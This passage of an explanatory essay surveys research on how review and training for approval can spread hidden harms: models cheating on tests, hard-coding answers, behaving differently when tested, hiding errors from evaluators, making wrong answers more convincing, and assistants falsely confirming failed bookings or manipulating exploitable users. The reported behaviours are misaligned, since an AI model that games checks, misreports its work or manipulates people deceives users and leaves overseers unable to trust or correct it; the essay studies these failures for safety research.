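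Pan and colleagues also describe a separate 2024 study led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, as measured by simulated users. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. This is closer to a hidden harm than the essay result, because the tweets did improve on the stated goal, which did not cover toxicity.

Newer models still follow incorrect feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 184 programming problems after swapping the expected answers of two visible tests, which made both tests wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. Correct hidden tests measured whether the program worked. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse on the hidden tests over successive rounds, and for most the largest drop came right after the first feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had kept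 improving when the visible tests were correct. Most of the models used obvious tricks, such as hard-coding an expected answer, less often than they drifted into solving a slightly different problem, which is harder for a reviewer to notice.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so the reviewer's objection is wrong and a model can pass only by cheating. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised their average pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83% and their cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. On these figures, retrying with feedback adds more cheating than good work only if more than three in eight tasks are impossible. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

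When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. GPT-5 may therefore have done much of its cheating because it had no other way to finish the task. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Long retry loops can be worse. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents repeatedly optimize code using measured results. The optimizations improved the measured score without improving the real task 73.8% of the time on a benchmark of code for graphics chips and 46.8% of the time on a benchmark of algorithm problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave models a memory that lasted through ten games of Wordle, which had a loophole involving the hidden answer. Three of the five models tested exploited the loophole, often only after several wins and losses, and a model that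 had exploited it once almost always did so again.

### Does repeated revision make code less secure?

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, had GPT-4o revise each of ten secure programs ten times in a row, with nobody checking the code in between. They report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities, the average number per program is easier to interpret than this percentage. That average rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three.

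Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for requests for better security. When asked to make a memory function faster, the model began by removing the check that kept data within bounds. About a quarter of the security-focused revisions made the program safer overall, mostly in the first three rounds. The prompts asked for improvements and didn't reject anything, so the experiment shows what repeated editing can do but doesn't test the effect of a reviewer's objections.

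*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, an automatic scanner found more vulnerabilities than at the start in 43.7% of the programs. For three other models, the paper gives the share of programs with an increase in serious vulnerabilities, which was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because this count is stricter, the figures don't show how much of the difference is progress. The average number of serious vulnerabilities hardly changed for any of the three, and it fell slightly for Claude and DeepSeek. These results suggest that revision by newer models still makes some programs less secure, but doesn't make programs steadily less secure on average.

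The same study includes one of the most direct tests of whether rejecting visible faults adds hidden ones. In one version of the loop, the scanner rejected every revision by GPT-5-Nano that introduced a vulnerability it could detect. No program ended up with more serious detectable vulnerabilities than it started with. But another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed the final programs and found that 20.8% had more security weaknesses of a kind the scanner misses, compared with 12.5% when nothing checked the revisions. In one example, the model was asked to "simplify the code" and deleted a function that checked users' input, and the scanner did not flag the change.

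This is what we would expect if Wentworth's argument is right, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 96 programs per method. If that is the sample size, the difference is 20 programs against 12, which could easily be chance. Combining the scanner with functional tests brought the figure back to 12.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan led the model to make larger changes, but the number of changed lines they report was almost the same with and without the scanner.

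Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, compared programs that models wrote from a single request with programs they built up over three requests. This study also involved no rejection. For GPT-5, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 51.4% with one request to 39.7% with three. Most of the decline occurred because fewer programs worked, which a user would notice. Among working programs, the insecure share rose from 17.5% to 23.4%.

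### When feedback leads to repairs

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found that all seven models tested passed more Python exercises when shown their error messages. With up to four repair attempts, pass rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of exercises and by 16 to 30 on another, mostly in the first two repairs. Models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer.

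These gains are relative to a single attempt, so some of them might have come from simply trying again. Verma's smallest model also gained 12 points over a single attempt when it received feedback, but it gained more from blind retries. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) had already found that repair doesn't always beat independent sampling with the same budget. Arimbur's comparison with resampling suggests that repair is more useful for capable models. But the same tests were used to trigger a repair and to judge whether it had succeeded, so a program that passed them without solving the problem would have counted as fixed.

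*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of real repairs. The researchers gave three coding agents, all running on the same model, working but insecure programs that the agents had written themselves. After seeing which security tests had failed, the agents fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities without breaking the programs. Feedback can work very well when the reviewer can see the harm and point to it.

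An earlier fix helped the agents on a variant of the original task, but not on a different task with the same type of vulnerability. On the variant, they made the same type of mistake on 36.7% of attempts without an earlier fix and on 13.9% with the fix still in the conversation. In a new session, the fix made almost no difference even on variants, unless the agent had written itself a note. A rejection can therefore affect the rest of a conversation but have no effect on later ones until developers use it for training.

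### What happens to each rejected answer

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after every rejection in a small experiment on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. An AI reviewer without the correct answers then accepted or rejected each solution. After a rejection, Gemini saw the criticism and revised its solution once. The reviewers included Gemini itself and gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer.

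| Result of the rejection | Gemini as reviewer | gpt-oss-20b as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 (15%) | 12 (43%) |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 (39%) | 12 (43%) |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 (15%) | 3 (11%) |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 (25%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 |

Gemini caught more of its own mistakes than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected 18 correct answers. It kept 15 of them (83%) despite the criticism, and the three it changed all became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong, its final score would have been 43, lower than with no review. Its actual score rose to 58 with self-review, a gain that could be chance, and to 64 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer.

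Revised answers were right much less often than those accepted at once. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, 71% of the answers accepted at once were right, compared with 46% of those returned after a rejection. With self-review, the figures were 83% and 41%. Answers to harder problems are rejected more often, so revision may not have caused the difference.

### Telling repair from concealment

Tanveer's categories are a good start, but they don't show concealment, because nobody reviewed the revised answers and so it isn't known how many of the new wrong answers would have passed. A study of concealment would need to record whether the reviewer now accepts each revision and whether the original fault is gone, according to a check the system never sees. In code, hidden tests can provide that check. For the briefing, someone would have to trace the claim to its source and see whether the recommendation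 still follows. If acceptance rises while results on the hidden check stay flat or fall, the revisions are removing signs of faults without fixing the faults.

The study would also need a comparison group in which the same system makes the same number of fresh attempts at the same rejected tasks. Otherwise the difficulty of those tasks could look like an effect of feedback. Another group, told only that the draft failed, as in Verma's experiment, would show whether the stated reason matters. Some objections should be false, to measure how often the system spoils correct work to satisfy them.

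Showing the final version to a reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation takes less work, and in the essay experiment it was enough to expose the inflated scores. But it only catches faults that a new reader can notice. For example, a second council officer might ask what "substantially" means but, like the first, probably wouldn't read the 200-page study.

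## How training on approved outputs changes the system

Training extends the effect of review beyond a single conversation. The company behind the shop owner's AI might train it on the programs that customers accepted, release the new version and start collecting approvals again. Customers would then review a different mix of outputs than they did in the first round.

### Ten rounds of approval

In the first resampling example, the reviewer rejected every visible failure and accepted 60 good outputs for every 5 with a hidden harm, a share of 7.7%. Assume that training copies the accepted outputs perfectly, so that the new system produces good and harmful outputs in exactly those proportions. After one round the visible failures are gone. What happens next depends on whether reviewers accept harmful outputs and good ones at different rates. If they accept a fraction h of the harmful outputs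 and g of the good ones, each further round multiplies the odds of harm against good by h/g:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × (h/g)^t

The starting odds are 5 to 60, or 0.083. The hidden-harm share then changes as follows:

| Harmful outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 16% | 32% | 72% |
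| 80% | 80% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.7% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A small difference in one round of selection becomes large after ten, because each round starts where the last one ended. The first row covers cases where harm makes an output more attractive, as confident wording did for wrong answers. The approval rate there also rises over the ten rounds, from 81% to 85%, so a developer who tracked only approvals would think the product was slowly improving.

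Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were considering services like Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked this way, and developers can train new models on it. If users choose among many candidates, each round of training multiplies a picture's probability by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is its appeal. Over repeated rounds, the average appeal rises towards the highest level that the first model could produce, and less appealing pictures disappear.

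In another experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, a model generated small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as planes, and an image classifier selected among them, favouring those it could label confidently, whatever the label. The mix of kinds became more uneven over successive rounds because some kinds were easier to label. A hidden harm could spread in the same way if it tends to come with something reviewers like.

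When real pictures made up two thirds of each round's training data, the mix stayed roughly even. Outside data has a similar effect in the first row of the table. If half of each round's data always had the original 7.7% share of harm, the system's share would level off at about 9%. If that half contained no harm, the share would fall towards zero, but developers would need examples free of a harm their reviewers can't see.

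The table also assumes that reviewers' standards never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. Without outside data, the model can end up producing only one kind of output, which users have come to prefer. A kind with a large enough initial advantage will be the one that remains. With enough outside data, the model and the users' tastes always reach the same final state, wherever they started.

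### Real training copies imperfectly

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of this loop with a 14-billion-parameter language model that wrote complete video games. The reviewer was a program that accepted any game that launched without errors. Each round, the researchers trained the model on its accepted games and 111 reference games. For kinds of games it never trained on, the share that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. If the model had copied its training games perfectly, the share would have reached 100% after one round.

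The difference between what the reviewer accepted and what the retrained system produces is the second term of Price's equation. Here it slowed the improvement, and it would presumably also slow the spread of a hidden harm.

Zhou and colleagues then repeated the first round with a lenient check that had accepted 887 of 888 games. Afterwards, 8.6% of the model's games launched, which is no real change. The odds rule predicts this result when a reviewer accepts nearly everything.

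### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning instead of training directly on accepted outputs. The system earns a reward for each output and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original system

where β sets the size of the penalty. The system that does best on this measure gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If r is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, a smaller β favours accepted outputs more strongly. Dorner and colleagues proved that as β approaches zero, the best system's outputs approach the distribution that rejection sampling would give. Their proof covers a single request with a discrete set of possible answers and a fixed pass mark.

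In the original example, the share of visible failures falls from 35% to 17% when β is 1, and to 0.4% when β is 0.2. There are still 12 good outputs for each hidden harm at every β, because both earn the same reward. If reinforcement learning reached the optimum for β = 0.2, hidden harms would therefore make up 7.7% of outputs, the same share as with patient resampling.

That result holds only if the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same output. If verdicts vary, the average reward for an output is its acceptance rate, and training pushes towards whatever reviewers accept most often. When reviewers accept 95% of harmful outputs and 80% of good ones, the system that scores best on the training objective has a hidden-harm share of 27% at β = 0.1 and 63% at β = 0.05. As β approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. A single training run with a weak penalty can therefore raise the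 share as much as many rounds of filtering. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, t rounds of retraining have exactly the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The researchers found that it works like natural selection. Wrong answers die out if the checker accepts them less often than correct ones, and take over if it accepts them more often. The size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python and randomly corrupted the checker's verdicts, the model's accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

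### Rare tricks

So far, we have assumed that every harmful output is equally likely to be accepted. In practice, some will be much more convincing than others, so the average acceptance rate predicts only the next round.

Suppose a system produces 9,230 good outputs and 770 harmful ones in every 10,000. Reviewers accept 80% of the good outputs and half of the harmful ones, except for one harmful output that uses a trick and always passes. After ten rounds of training on the accepted outputs, the harmful share has fallen from 7.7% to 0.2%. But in each round, outputs that use the trick become 1.25 times as common relative to good ones, so the harmful share is back to 8% after 30 rounds and reaches 88% after 50. A developer who measured acceptance rates at the start would have concluded that review was removing the harm.

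Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this kind of failure in real training. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that had the right answers but also accepted some wrong ones. When the checker accepted near misses, by about the 50th training step it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began to write imitation computer code followed by a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Collapse could happen even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Random mistakes by the checker only slowed training.

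Anyone reading the imitation code would have noticed the problem, so the harm wasn't hidden. But the checker couldn't detect it, and for the same reason training would favour a trick that people can't detect.

A model can also get worse after improving early on, without any rare trick. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows mathematically that repeated retraining on checked data pulls a model towards the checker's beliefs. If those beliefs are slightly wrong, the model can improve at first because the checker removes random errors, but it later levels off or gets worse as it takes on the checker's mistakes.

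The odds rule's biggest omission is behaviour that the system never showed before training. Rad and colleagues point out that in their model, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability can never appear. Real language models give almost any text some small probability, and training on one output also makes similar outputs more likely, including ones that no reviewer has seen. Acceptance rates measured on the original system can't show which of these outputs reviewers will approve.

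### Objectives that leave something out

The odds rule doesn't explain why harmful outputs would win more approval than good ones. One possible reason is that avoiding the harm uses resources that could have gone towards winning approval. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine receives an objective that counts only some of the attributes and keeps improving its score until it can get no higher.

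Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the machine could lower it to get more of an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the problem with a social media feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 17.6. The machine's objective counts only revenue and engagement, so it keeps rising as the machine shifts resources towards them. The total can first rise to 20, when all four attributes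 equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, below its starting value, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that total value eventually falls below any given level under every incomplete objective that increases with each attribute it counts, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that, for any level of total value, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns can be enough to ensure this.

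A reviewer's approval is an incomplete objective because it leaves out whatever the reviewer can't see. But the theorems apply only if the omitted attribute competes with approval for resources. Training for approval might remove the extra login that annoys the shop's customers, but a security check that nobody notices uses almost no resources, so removing it would gain little approval. The theorems also describe optimization that runs to completion, whereas developers can stop early or penalize large changes.

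Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by updating the objective often enough, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly. People must also be able to see the current level of every attribute, including the omitted ones, which they can't do for a hidden harm.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

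*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what RLHF produces when evaluators see only part of what the system did. For example, an evaluator might read a log of an AI's work without seeing the computer it worked on. Evaluators infer what probably happened and prefer whichever record suggests the better result, so RLHF trains the system to do what looks best to them.

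In one of the paper's examples, an AI installs a software package and can choose to hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with an error message is worth −6, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −8, because nobody knows to fix it. If half of all attempts succeed, an attempt is worth 2 on average when the AI shows errors and 1 when it hides them.

The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention the package, either the installation failed and the AI hid the error, or the AI never tried to install it, an outcome worth 0. An evaluator who thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure values this log at −2. To that evaluator, hiding errors appears to be worth 4 on average, compared with 2 for showing them, so training favours hiding them. An evaluator would prefer the system that shows its errors only if they put the chance of a hidden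 failure above 75%.

Lang and colleagues say a system shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the best possible system and, on average, makes evaluators overestimate its results by more than the best system does. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Suspicious evaluators can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log unless the AI turns on detailed logging. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, but a detailed log reduces that to 8 by wasting the reader's time. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log means the AI skipped the job, the silent installation looks worth only 5, while the detailed one looks worth 8. Training then favours the detailed log, even though the silent installation is worth more. This is called overjustification, and it means that the system does worse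 than the best possible one but evaluators underestimate it less.

The paper's main theorem is that if RLHF favours a system that isn't truly the best, and doesn't favour the one that is, the favoured system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any system,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

The favoured system looks better than the best one but is worse, so its apparent quality minus its actual quality must be larger. The reviewer must therefore overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best system.

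The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, that evaluators' choices follow the same formula as the reward model's, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds the best-looking behaviour. It doesn't show how often RLHF will favour the wrong system. In the unrealistic case where evaluators know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly, apparent and true value are equal on average even if evaluators see nothing, because they can work out how often a blank log hides a failure. Evaluators' beliefs from before training may be badly out of date afterwards, because training can make hidden failures much more common.

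Overjustification also shows that poor visibility doesn't always produce hidden harm. The reader can see the tedious log and still prefer it to uncertainty.

### Weeds that came to resemble rice

Both theorems describe idealized optimizers. Agriculture provides a real case in which repeatedly removing what looked bad changed the source.

Barnyard grass is a common weed in rice fields. It usually sprawls and has red stems, but one form grows upright with green stems, much like young rice. In the 1930s, the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds evolve to resemble crops. Ye, Tang and colleagues tested the idea in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (2019) by comparing the genomes of the two forms from China's Yangtze River basin. The study used 328 plant samples, according to Zhejiang University's announcement, *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides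 evidence on crop mimicry* (2019).

The rice-like form descended from the ordinary one about 1,000 years ago and has less genetic diversity, which suggests that only some plants survived to found it. Ye and colleagues also found signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of them, LAZY1, controls how far the side shoots lean outwards.

Farmers traditionally weeded rice by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Kenneth Olsen, who co-authored the study described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, explains there that over hundreds of generations this favoured weeds that looked like rice. The rice-like form has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, and Olsen suspects this is because farmers there use machines. Other ways of removing weeds favour other traits. *Genomic insights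 into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, a study of barnyard grasses from 16 rice-producing countries, found several mutations that make the plants resistant to herbicides.

The explanation rests on genetics and history because nobody recorded the weeding as it happened. It is still good evidence that rejection by appearance can produce a population that is harder to detect, without either the weed or the farmer intending it. This requires only variation in appearance, inheritance and a reviewer who judges by appearance, and training on approved outputs can meet all three conditions.

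The case doesn't show that weeding was a mistake. An unweeded field would presumably have had far more weeds, even if they were easier to spot. The mimics also did not necessarily do more damage per plant than ordinary barnyard grass. In terms of the four questions, the case shows how a source can change but provides little evidence about whether review increases total harm.

### Organisms that stopped reproducing when tested

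The second case comes from a computer simulation, where selection and its results are much easier to observe. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with small programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. They could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study how the programs coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving faster copying.

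After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly outside it.

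Ofria changed the test inputs to match those in the main environment, but copying speeds still rose. The organisms performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed the tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

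This shows that selection can make even very simple programs, with no understanding of testing, behave differently under test. It doesn't show how likely AI training is to do the same. The organisms mutated randomly over many generations, and fast copying was an advantage in itself everywhere except in the test. Likewise, a weed that escapes the farmer gets to spread its seeds. An AI output that carries a hidden harm has no such advantage of its own. Training for approval spreads the harm only if the harm helps outputs win approval or tends to accompany something that does.

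The comparison is closer when developers reward one thing and test for another. For example, they might train a coding agent to finish as many tasks as possible while using a separate check to reject versions that cheat. Cheating is then an advantage during training as long as the check doesn't catch it, just as fast copying was for Ofria's organisms.

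## Experiments on training for human approval

In theory, training on approvals makes a harm more common if the harm makes outputs more likely to be approved. Researchers can test this by training a language model for approval and then checking whether people accept more of its mistakes.

### Wrong answers became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. Answers to both tasks could be checked. Several people working without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and the coding problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

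Automated rewards replaced human approval during training. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained one on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It matched individual reviewers' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the reviewers matched each other (0.63).

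People then reviewed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

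| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it rose because reviewers caught fewer mistakes, not because the model made more. After training with the specialized reward model, reviewers did worse than random guessing.

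The first two columns also show that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs, rather than to right and wrong outputs alike. Reviewers make an error when they accept a wrong output and avoid one when they accept a right output. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, then for every 100 programs the reviewers accepted about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. With the general reward model, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one per 100. With the specialized model, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones.

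Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and the fabricated evidence was more convincing. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because of statistics the model had made up. The wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't taking less care.

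Many of the wrong answers were probably hidden harms in the strict sense, because few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. It is less clear whether the bugs in the programs were, because a more demanding test would have exposed many of them, and some reviewers might have had time to write one.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They became suspicious when the models they trained with that code answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

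The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story the question was about, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model in training was given just the beginning of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to choose an answer. A model in this position can't learn to be right, so it can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

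The researchers then reran the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

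To find out how much the stories mattered, the researchers withheld them again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the stories explains most of the improvement. In their reproduction of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen somewhat as the reward rose. That no longer happened, even without the stories, so the decline must have depended on something else, such as the older model. The researchers didn't test which of their other changes removed it.

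According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often work with limited information too. The first author added that the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that Wen's paper never presents the restriction as a deliberate choice. An appendix to the paper lists what the reward models received, which doesn't include the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences.

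Despite this criticism, the human results hold for the models that Wen's team trained. The reviewers had the passage, and they still accepted many more wrong answers. The experiment gives much weaker support for the claim that this happens under standard training practice. For the questions, it shows what happens when the reward contains almost no information about the truth. Some real reviewing is like that, but a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would normally let the reward model read it.

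The programming result is more credible because its reward did contain some information about correctness, since many bad programs fail even easy tests. But Chandna and colleagues, who didn't rerun this task, found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short and that the model could write at most 384 tokens, a limit that might have encouraged dense code. The result also comes from only ten reviewers, and the average increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

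Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people review the outputs for 160 of the tasks. Accuracy rose, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than under the original rewards. For programs, this is good evidence that the lenient reward, rather than training in general, made the mistakes convincing. The comparison is less informative for questions. The new reward did not encourage good arguments, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and many reviewers chose "unsure".

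The critique also has a gap, because no people reviewed the answers from the corrected experiment. The model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and those wrong answers may have become more convincing, though its better accuracy could outweigh this. If people accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen's team measured for the general reward model, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, the number of wrong answers accepted would still fall from 24 to 20 per 100 questions.

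Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry that training for human approval rewards misleading people, but they doubt that Wen's experiments show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where paid annotators give the approval. They think training on user feedback is more dangerous, and Carroll had already helped lead a study of it.

### Users who reward the wrong answer

Paid annotators follow instructions and judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers about their own lives, often want a particular answer, and may reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can use what users reveal to learn which tricks work on which users.

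Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an AI assistant on feedback from simulated users. An AI model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and rated the assistant's replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the assistant on both groups.

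One of the four settings involved a hidden harm. The assistant tried to book a restaurant, hotel, flight or event, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. In one conversation, a user wanted a table for an anniversary dinner, and the assistant confirmed the date and time although the reservation system was down. The user would probably have given a lower rating after arriving at the restaurant.

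In the other settings, the user could read everything that mattered. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to drink, steal or take drugs, and gave better ratings when it encouraged them. Others asked whether to try something risky, or wanted agreement with their political views. In one example, the assistant told a chef recovering from addiction that a small dose of heroin before an important evening was a great idea. An outside reader would reject this answer at once, but the simulated user approved of it because it was what he wanted to hear.

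The assistant was a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It behaved well in most settings at first, but within a few rounds it was often harmful. Williams and colleagues measured most of this by having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations, and they graphed the increases without giving exact percentages. They saw the same pattern with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

These increases don't show how common the problem would be among real users, because the researchers instructed the simulated ones to reward bad behaviour. For example, they had therapy users who wanted encouragement rate it highly. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic, since users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The experiments do show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such a weakness in user ratings, even when its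 earlier safety training discourages the behaviour.

A further experiment weakens the objection that the users were artificial. The researchers made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable and had the rest reward sensible advice. The assistant learned to give harmful answers to the 2% and treated the others properly. In a demonstration, the researchers gave the trained model two nearly identical messages from a man who had shouted at his colleagues and his wife. The model praised him for facing up to his anger when the background notes described him as independent, but told him to assert his dominance when they described him as gullible. Such clear labels made targeting easy, but in follow-up tests with half the users exploitable, the model could also learn to use subtler cues, with somewhat more difficulty.

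A developer can miss this kind of harm even when the user can plainly see it. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. On one sycophancy test, where higher scores are worse, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored 0.13. Toxicity also fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10. A developer who relied on these scores would have missed the harm, because the test questions didn't resemble messages from the users the model had learned to exploit.

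### Rejecting the lie produced a subtler one

Williams and colleagues also tested adding a second reviewer. Before training, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and rejected the ones it judged harmful, even if the user had liked them. This reduced harm in several cases but didn't reliably eliminate it.

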